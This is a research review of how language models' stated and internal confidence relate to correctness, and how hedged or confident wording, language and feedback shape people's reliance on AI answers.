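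The table shows how well several signals separated each kind of error from right answers, measured by AUC, when Llama 3.1 8B answered a set of science questions. The probes are small networks trained on answers marked right or wrong.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that never vary |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Entropy of meaning clusters | 0.88 | 0.46 |
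| Probe of the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe of a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The entropy measure collapses partly because of how it is defined. It measures agreement across repeated samples, so errors that never vary look slightly more trustworthy than the right answers, some of which do vary. The drop for P(True) and the probes is more informative because neither relies on repeated samples.

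These figures imply that agreement between samples could become a worse guide as models improve. An AUC against a mixture of errors is the average of the AUCs for each kind, weighted by how common each is. If a model makes 80 errors that vary and 20 that don't, the entropy measure has an AUC of 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.46, or 0.80. If a better model makes only 20 errors that vary but still 20 that don't, and the separate AUCs stay the same, the measure's overall AUC falls to 0.67. The better model makes fewer than half as many errors, but a style based on agreement can't mark them as well.

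A second model can help because different models tend to be wrong about different things. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B always repeated it. A system could use a second model to check the answer and decide how sure the wording should sound. The wording would then be a better guide to whether the answer is true, but it would no longer match the first model's own confidence, as faithful uncertainty requires.

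### Biased readings of confidence

Models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own reply than when a user supplies it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* measured this in six open models by presenting each option of a multiple-choice question both ways. On average, confidence in the model's "own" answer was higher by 0.16 when measured with P(True), 0.18 with stated percentages and 0.27 with ratings such as "high" or "very low".

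A bias of that size can change the wording. If a model would give a user's answer a P(True) of 0.65, it would give the same answer 0.81 as its own reply. That is above 0.75, the threshold above which the Irvine rule for GPT-3.5 used "I am sure". The simplest correction is to present the answer as the user's before asking for confidence. This lowered the ECE by an average of 0.10 with P(True) and by more with the other two methods, though it barely changed the stated confidence of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

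In the same tests, the chat format appeared to be a minor cause of overconfidence. When the researchers read confidence from the answer tokens, instruction tuning raised the ECE by 13 points on average, and adding the chat format raised it by another 3.

Systems that can't use token probabilities often ask the model for a confidence rating instead. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what such ratings measure. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose either to pass it on to an imaginary user or to reply "I don't know". Kumaran then compared how well the rating predicted whether the answer was right with how well it predicted whether the model would pass it on.

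In four models answering without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, ratings on a labelled scale predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.53 to 0.65, while calibrated token probabilities reached 0.62 to 0.80. The ratings predicted the model's later decision better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 AUC. For token probabilities, the median difference was only 0.02. The ratings showed the same pattern in four reasoning models.

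This gap could arise even if the ratings are only noisy estimates of correctness, because a model that stands by every answer it rated above some cut-off will have ratings that predict its decisions well. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision but was close to chance at predicting correctness. This is good evidence that the ratings contain something besides an estimate of correctness, provided that the token probabilities captured most of what the model could tell about its accuracy. A style based on such ratings would partly convey how likely the model is to stick to its answer, which readers could easily mistake for how likely the answer is to be true.

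Stated confidence is also a poor guide to token probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two in 30 open models on eight classification tasks. Across questions, the average correlation between them was only 0.135. One reason is that many models rate their confidence near the top of the scale for almost every answer, which leaves little variation to correlate with the token probabilities. Adding praise or criticism to the prompt could raise the ratings without bringing them closer to the token probabilities.

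Instruction tuning again raised confidence without making it more accurate. The expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence averaged 0.29 for the instruction-tuned models and 0.19 for the base models. The correlation was slightly higher after tuning (0.17 compared with 0.12), but the difference could be due to chance.

### Does trained confidence carry over to new subjects?

Fine-tuning can correct much of this bias on familiar questions. Subjects left out of the training data are a harder test, because a user who has learned what a chatbot's "fairly sure" means on trivia will probably read it the same way in a legal answer.

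In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), Steyvers, Belem and Smyth trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state accurate confidence numbers. For each training question, they measured agreement across ten sampled answers, looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to state that figure. If answers with 90% agreement were right only 60% of the time, the model learned to state about 60%.

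The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 mini after training on the first three question sets together. The last three were new to it.

| Test questions | AUC, before → after | ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.04 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.06 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.42 → 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 |
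| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 |

On subjects from the training data, the researchers estimate that fine-tuning lowered the ECE by 0.57 and raised the AUC by 0.17. On new subjects, the changes were only 0.03 and 0.05. The model became somewhat better at ranking its answers in every subject, but its confidence remained quite inaccurate on medicine and law and became less accurate on common misconceptions. The gains on familiar subjects also look large because the original model's confidence was mostly around 0.9 on questions it usually got wrong.

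On the new subjects, training a model to express confidence in one way also didn't help it express confidence in another. A model that had learned to state accurate numbers was no better at picking which of two questions it was more likely to get right, and vice versa. Training GPT-4.1 mini on both tasks together gave the best results on the new subjects, with ECEs of 0.13 to 0.15 and AUCs of 0.66 to 0.79. These tests used explicit numbers, and if learning to state a number doesn't improve a simple comparison, there is little reason to assume it would improve tone or the choice of detail.

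The researchers also tried training on agreement without correcting it for accuracy. The AUC hardly changed, but the ECE on new questions from the training subjects was 0.23 to 0.40 instead of 0.04 to 0.08, because the model learned to report its overconfidence faithfully. This difference shows how much calibration worsens when wording is matched to the model's belief instead of the truth. Developers can easily correct agreement for accuracy when they have marked answers on the right subject, but users ask questions on every subject.

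### Misplaced hedges in a shared puzzle

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*, a paper from Microsoft and Harvard, showed how readers respond when hedges follow a poor confidence signal. In the paper's puzzle, one partner sees a target pattern of four pieces and gives instructions. The other partner, GPT-4.1, chooses from 24 similar pieces and reports what it has done. If the instruction is "place the pink spiral piece" and there are two pink spirals, GPT-4.1 may place the wrong one and simply report that it has placed the pink spiral.

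The 210 participants took the instructor's role in recorded games. For each move, they rated how confident the AI sounded and how likely it was to have chosen the right piece. They then accepted the move, gave a more specific instruction, or asked for a change, an explanation or a check. Only 36% of the moves were right, so a participant who judged them well would have accepted a minority.

The researchers split participants into five groups of 41 to 43 people and changed only the message or the view of the board. The first group saw the AI's default messages. The second saw the same messages with a precise description of the piece the AI had placed. The third and fourth saw the descriptions plus some hedges. For the third group, the researchers used the correct answers to place hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the fourth, they placed hedges according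 to the model's own uncertainty. The fifth group saw the default messages and the board itself.

The researchers measured the model's uncertainty by separately asking it to assign a probability to each of the 24 pieces, then calculating the entropy of those probabilities. A move got a hedge if the entropy was above 1.34, roughly that of an even split between four pieces. They chose this cut-off so that hedges would be about as common as errors in the recorded games.

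The last column converts the acceptance rates to AUC with the formula for yes-or-no judgements.

| What people saw | How sure the AI sounded (0–100) | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default messages | 86 | 79% | 78% | 0.50 |
| Precise descriptions | 86 | 79% | 57% | 0.61 |
| Descriptions, hedges placed using the truth | 59 | 74% | 36% | 0.69 |
| Descriptions, hedges placed by the model's uncertainty | 57 | 60% | 50% | 0.55 |
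| Default messages and the board | 83 | 65% | 30% | 0.67 |

With default messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. Precise descriptions cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without making the AI sound any less sure. People can check a description against their instruction and notice, for example, that the AI named the wrong piece, so precise descriptions are a useful safeguard even when the model doesn't know it is wrong.

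Hedges in the right places cut acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points, which was only just statistically significant. People then judged the moves about as well as those who could see the board. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty made the AI sound just as unsure, but people's judgements were no better than with descriptions alone. The AUC was lower, though that difference could be due to chance.

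### What the false alarms and missed errors cost

The researchers compared how people treated the same moves with and without the hedges that the model's uncertainty had triggered.

| Moves | Accepted with description only | Accepted in the group with the model's hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a hedge | 57% | 41% |
| Right, with a hedge (false alarm) | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, without a hedge (missed error) | 56% | 62% |
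| Right, without a hedge | 69% | 72% |

Hedging reduced acceptance of right moves by 38 percentage points, more than twice the 16-point drop for wrong moves. People had good reason to accept the right moves, because the description matched their instruction, but the hedge led many of them not to. The model's uncertainty triggered 42 hedges, 29 on wrong moves and 13 on right ones. If everyone had judged all 42 moves, the hedges would have prevented the average person from accepting about 4.6 wrong moves (29 × 16%) and 4.9 right ones (13 × 38%). The hedges would therefore have been worthwhile only if accepting a wrong move was worse than rejecting a right one.

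Acceptance of missed errors rose from 56% to 62%, as one would expect if people took the absence of a hedge as a sign that the move was right. But the evidence for this is weak. The figures for false alarms and missed errors are descriptive, with no significance test. In the group where the researchers had used the truth to place the hedges, acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge instead fell from 51% to 37%. Those people also thought the AI sounded less sure on the moves without a hedge, so a few hedges seem to have made them warier in general.

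Participants also received no feedback, so they could not have learned how reliable a missing hedge was as a signal. *Learning to Trust* (2026) studies how people adjust to such signals when they get feedback. A direct test of amplified trust would let people learn over many answers that the style is reliable, then show them a confident error.

The failure of the model's hedges is weak evidence about how hedging would work with a better signal. Over all 554 analysed moves, the model's belief in the piece it had placed predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.65, but on the moves in the human study the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The hedges landed on wrong moves 69% of the time, but random hedges would have done so about 64% of the time because most of the moves were wrong. The experiment was therefore close to a test of random hedges.

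Further tests on GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 suggest why the signal was so weak. When the researchers made the instructions vaguer, the models made more mistakes and their entropy rose clearly. When the researchers instead added pieces that resembled the target, accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points at each step, but entropy rose only about a fifth as much as it had with vaguer instructions. The models often switched their top choice to a single similar piece and were almost as confident in it as they had been in the right one. An entropy rule can't catch these mistakes because it only detects doubt among several options.

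An AI might make better use of a weak signal by asking a question than by hedging, since the partner's reply can settle which piece was meant. GPT-5 asked for clarification on 22% of the instructions that had led the original AI to place a wrong piece, and on 11% of those that had led it to place a right one. The other two models rarely asked.

People rated the more useful interactions as less smooth. Default messages, which gave no information about which moves were right, got the highest smoothness rating (4.1 out of 5). The two groups that saw hedges gave a rating of 3.3, and people who could see the board gave 3.0. If annotators judge messages by how smoothly the exchange goes, preference training will push a model towards the default style.

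### Assured wording and checking

People who know something about a subject can still catch a confident error by following the reasoning, but an assured style may discourage them from trying. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about it, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, and in the rest the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

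The researchers also varied the wording. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", neutral ones used "likely" and "suggests", and confident ones used "definitely" and "it is evident that". The paper calls this tone, but the changes are mostly explicit statements of doubt or certainty.

| Wording | Reported an error in the reasoning | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
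|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording made people less likely to report an error, but it did not measurably change how much they agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. Surveys that measure only trust would therefore miss the effect.

Park and colleagues interpret the drop as reduced scrutiny, but the percentages seem to include the 15.5% of people who reported errors in sound reasoning. The three figures average about 46%, which is close to the average for all four kinds of reasoning (48%) and well below the average for the three flawed kinds (58%). Some of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms. If so, confident wording would have made people less willing to report any error, real or not.

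People who missed an error gave average ratings of 4.1 for agreement and 3.1 for trust, almost the same as the 4.2 and 3.2 from people who read sound reasoning. Those who noticed the error gave 3.3 and 2.0. Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice. People noticed them 39% of the time, compared with 69% for contradictions, and confident wording seemed to hide them more than other flaws. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in unaltered reasoning from six current vision models.

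The wording in this experiment was unrelated to any model's internal confidence, and moral verdicts have no agreed right answer, so the size of the effect may differ for factual questions. The direction still matters, because matching style to confidence gives confident errors, which most need checking, the wording that made people least likely to report a flaw. A developer could limit the damage by marking high confidence with plain statements instead of words like "definitely", since people in this experiment were about as likely to report errors with neutral wording as with hedged wording.

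## How readers differ in what they take from the same wording

Even when a model's internal confidence is accurate, its wording conveys that confidence only if readers interpret it as the developer intended. People may read the same hedge as different probabilities, and one person may read it differently in another language or after weeks of use. The evidence covers how people read explicit hedges and how they learn from confidence numbers and an assistant's overall track record.

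### One phrase, many probabilities

*"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) draws on several older surveys of how people interpret phrases like "likely". In one from 1982, the middle half of the readings of "likely" ran from 55% to 85%. If a model writes "likely" whenever its answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average reader will understand it correctly, but about half of all readers will overestimate or underestimate that chance by 15 points or more.

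These differences harm calibration more than discrimination, which depends only on the order of the phrases. They also harm discrimination if readers hear different levels of confidence in phrases that the developer treats as equal. In the reliance test by Zhou and colleagues, 80% of people relied on answers that began "I'm pretty certain it's", but only 52% relied on those that began "I'm pretty sure it's". The test had 25 people, so that gap is only seven people.

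How people read a phrase also depends on the event. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes experiments in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event was common. When researchers controlled for how common the events were, people also took the phrase to mean a higher probability if the consequences were severe. A "possible" fatal side effect may therefore sound more probable than a "possible" mild one. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people's readings overlap enough for a standard scale of five phrases: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

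### The same people in two languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Models rarely comment on their confidence unprompted, so each prompt included ten sample answers, half hedged and half confident. Annotators then sorted the phrases GPT-4o used to express confidence into weak, moderate and strong, and classifiers trained on their labels sorted the Llama models' phrases.

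In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's confidence phrases were weak, compared with about 4% in English and 9% in French. Strong phrases made up 42% of the total in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. These patterns broadly match what linguists have found among speakers of those languages. The comparison is rough because it leaves out answers without a confidence phrase, and GPT-4o included one in 29% of its English answers and 77% of its Japanese ones.

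The researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. They dropped Mandarin because the models produced too few weak phrases in it. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "It is most likely". For each question, participants chose to use the answer or look it up later. Because the same people saw both languages, differences between speakers can't explain the results.

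People relied more on Japanese phrases than on English ones at all three strengths, so they gave less weight to the Japanese hedges. Reliance on weak and moderate phrases in French and German did not differ reliably from reliance on the English ones.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strong phrases | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
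| Overreliance risk (the product of the two) | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

Rathi and colleagues conclude that the extra hedges in Japanese don't protect readers, whose risk of overreliance is nearly 1.6 times as high as in English. But their measure leaves out how often the model uses strong phrases. In English, 42 of every 100 phrases are strong, so readers would rely on about 3.1 strongly worded wrong answers. In Japanese, at most 41 are strong, so the total could be as high as 4.8, but it would equal the English total if only 27 were strong. Hedged wrong answers would add to both totals, probably more in Japanese. Overreliance is clearly still a problem in Japanese, but the published figures don't show whether it is worse overall than in English.

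The phrases were typical of each language, not translations of one another. Annotators rated "I think it is X" as weak in Japanese but moderate in German. Japanese speakers hedge so routinely that "I think" may convey little doubt. A developer who translated an English style rule phrase by phrase could therefore understate the model's uncertainty to Japanese readers. A surrogate reader trained on English text, like the one Band and colleagues built, wouldn't detect the problem.

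### Doubt about the answer or about the system

Even within one language, small changes in the wording of a hedge can change what people think it refers to. In a 2024 experiment on medical questions, Kim and colleagues compared first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") with general ones ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). Participants, all in the United States, answered eight yes-or-no questions and could use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For two of those groups, a random half of the answers included hedges.

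The group that saw the AI's answers without hedges answered 63.9% of the questions correctly. First-person hedges raised this to 72.8%. General hedges raised it to 67.9%, but that increase could be due to chance. People without the AI did best, at 74.2%. Of these, 93% searched the web, compared with 19% of those who saw answers without hedges. The AI was wrong half the time. First-person hedges made up for most of the accuracy people lost by using it, but people still did no better with the AI than without it.

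The table breaks these results down. The percentages are estimates from separate statistical models, so they don't combine exactly.

| What people saw | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI, no hedges in any answer | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 73.6% | 92.2% | 43.6% |
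| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 75.7% | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| General group, answers without a hedge | 69.4% | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| General group, answers with a hedge | 70.3% | 83.1% | 48.0% |

People in the first-person group did about ten points better than the no-hedge group, even on answers without a hedge. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers seems to have made them warier of the whole system, as a few hedges did in the puzzle study. General hedges worked more as a signal about the individual answer. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the general-hedge group did no better than the no-hedge group.

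People's explanations fit this reading. In the first-person group, 21% attributed the hedges to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% in the general group, which more often blamed hard questions or conflicting sources. Only first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system. A few people across the two groups dismissed the hedges as a way to avoid liability or seem human.

In a confidence-matched style, each hedge should affect trust only in the answer that contains it. The wording that helped most when hedges were placed at random may therefore not be the best when they match the model's confidence. The evidence is mixed, though, because first-person hedges also lowered people's confidence in the particular answer, slightly more than general hedges did.

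### Learning what a confidence signal means

A reader who starts with the wrong interpretation might correct it with experience. In *Learning to Trust*, ZhaoBin Li and Mark Steyvers tested this with numbers instead of words. Each of 200 people watched coloured dots for a second, saw an AI's guess at the most common colour with a confidence percentage, and judged whether the guess was right. The colours were equally common, so only the percentage could help. Participants did this for 50 rounds and saw whether each judgement was correct.

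The AI was right half the time for everyone, but its confidence followed one of four patterns. The typical values in the table are medians calculated from the distributions the researchers used.

| Pattern | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | People's accuracy, first ten rounds | People's accuracy, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
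| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People adjusted to overconfidence and underconfidence within 50 rounds, and ended up about as accurate as those with the standard signal. Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that turns the stated confidence *c* into the reader's own probability *v*:

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

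Here *b* is general trust in the AI and *w* is sensitivity to its confidence. After each round, both change in proportion to the reader's error, which is 1 − *v* if the AI was right and −*v* if it was wrong. With the average starting values, a reader takes a stated 80% as 83%. With the average learning rates for the overconfident AI, the reader takes it as 75% after one wrong guess stated at 80%.

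People at first read a stated confidence of 50% as a roughly 65% chance that the AI was right. According to the formula, after 50 rounds they read it as about a 13% chance with the overconfident AI and a 92% chance with the underconfident one. Both groups had moved in the right direction, since answers given with 50% confidence were almost always wrong from the first AI and almost always right from the second.

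People found the reversed signal much harder to use. In that group, 44% were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 rounds, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. On average, they had stopped paying attention to the confidence instead of learning to invert it.

Real readers would learn more slowly than the participants did, because the signal in this experiment was almost perfect. Its AUC works out to about 0.998, far above what language models usually reach on factual questions. The participants also got immediate feedback and had no relevant knowledge of their own.

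### Learning without the right answers

Outside experiments, people often never find out whether an answer was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, though they studied an assistant's overall reliability rather than its confidence signals. People answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer.

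The two main conditions differed in whether the assistant argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or in none of them. The table shows how often it then persuaded people in the fifth, where it always disagreed with them. In Experiments 1 and 2, people were unsure about the fifth question. In Experiment 3, they had answered it correctly with 95% confidence on average, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer.

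| Experiment | Told the right answers? | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

When people got feedback, they relied more on the assistant that had been right, but without feedback the assistant's record made no reliable difference. People in Experiment 2 rated the always-wrong assistant as mistaken more often but followed it just as readily. Trust also started high. In a fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded people in 83% of first disagreements, compared with 50% for human advisers.

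Experiment 3 comes close to testing amplified trust directly. Of the people who had learned from feedback that the assistant was reliable, 67% gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% of those who had an equally reliable assistant but no feedback. Feedback helps people recognise a good source, but it also makes them more likely to accept that source's rare errors.

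Small biases in a confidence signal are hard to notice without feedback. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, gave people an AI that identified cities from photos with 70% accuracy. When its stated confidence averaged 80%, only 26% of participants noticed that it was overconfident. They took its advice more often than people whose AI averaged 70% confidence, but their accuracy rose by only 7 points with its help, compared with 12 points for the other group.

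In a second experiment, the researchers told people about the bias and gave them the right answers during a practice phase. About three quarters then recognised the bias, but they trusted the AI's predictions less and rejected more of its good advice, so their results did not improve. Warning people about the signal can make them trust the answers less instead of correcting how they read it.

An AI's confidence can also affect how confident readers are in themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's and could stay there after the AI was gone. Feedback on each decision weakened the effect.

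### Tone and length

None of these experiments tested whether people can learn what a model's tone or answer length means. People would probably need feedback to learn this too, because the need for feedback doesn't seem to depend on conversation. When the assistant in Experiment 3 gave only a one-line hint, its record again made a difference with feedback (25% against 6%) but almost none without it (19% against 16%).

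Readers probably won't learn to interpret answer length as quickly as a stated confidence level, because a stated 80% looks the same on every question, while what counts as a long answer depends on the question. By default, answers are also often longer when the model is less confident. Many people failed to learn a reversed signal like this even when it was nearly perfect, and length is a weak, noisy version of it. Removing the length cue is safer than expecting readers to invert it.

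### Fitting the style to readers or letting them learn it

A developer could choose phrases to match how readers already interpret them, or keep the style constant and let readers learn what it means. People mostly ask about things they don't know and leave much of what they are told unchecked, so the style has to work from the first answer. This favours matching existing interpretations, at least for each language. The developer could survey speakers of each language and build a separate phrase list from their interpretations.

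Fitting the style to each reader is riskier. The system would have to find out how each person interprets "likely", which may change with the subject and the stakes. If it strengthened its hedges for a reader who had been ignoring them, just as that reader started to take them seriously, the reader would end up too cautious.

The case for a constant style is that people who get feedback can correct for steady overconfidence or underconfidence. The exact probability behind a phrase then matters less than whether more confident phrases mark answers more likely to be right, and whether each phrase keeps its meaning. Keeping meanings stable is hard. Liu and Cohan found that the confidence behind a model's hedges shifts between sets of questions, and a model update could undo what users have learned. If answers marked "likely" go from being right 70% of the time to 90%, experienced users will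 trust them too little.

A developer could combine the two approaches by starting with a few phrases that most speakers of a language interpret the same way. After every update, the developer would re-measure how accurate the answers using each phrase are, and reassign the phrases so that each one keeps indicating the same accuracy. The product could also show users how earlier answers turned out when that is known, for example after code has been tested or the date of a forecast has passed.
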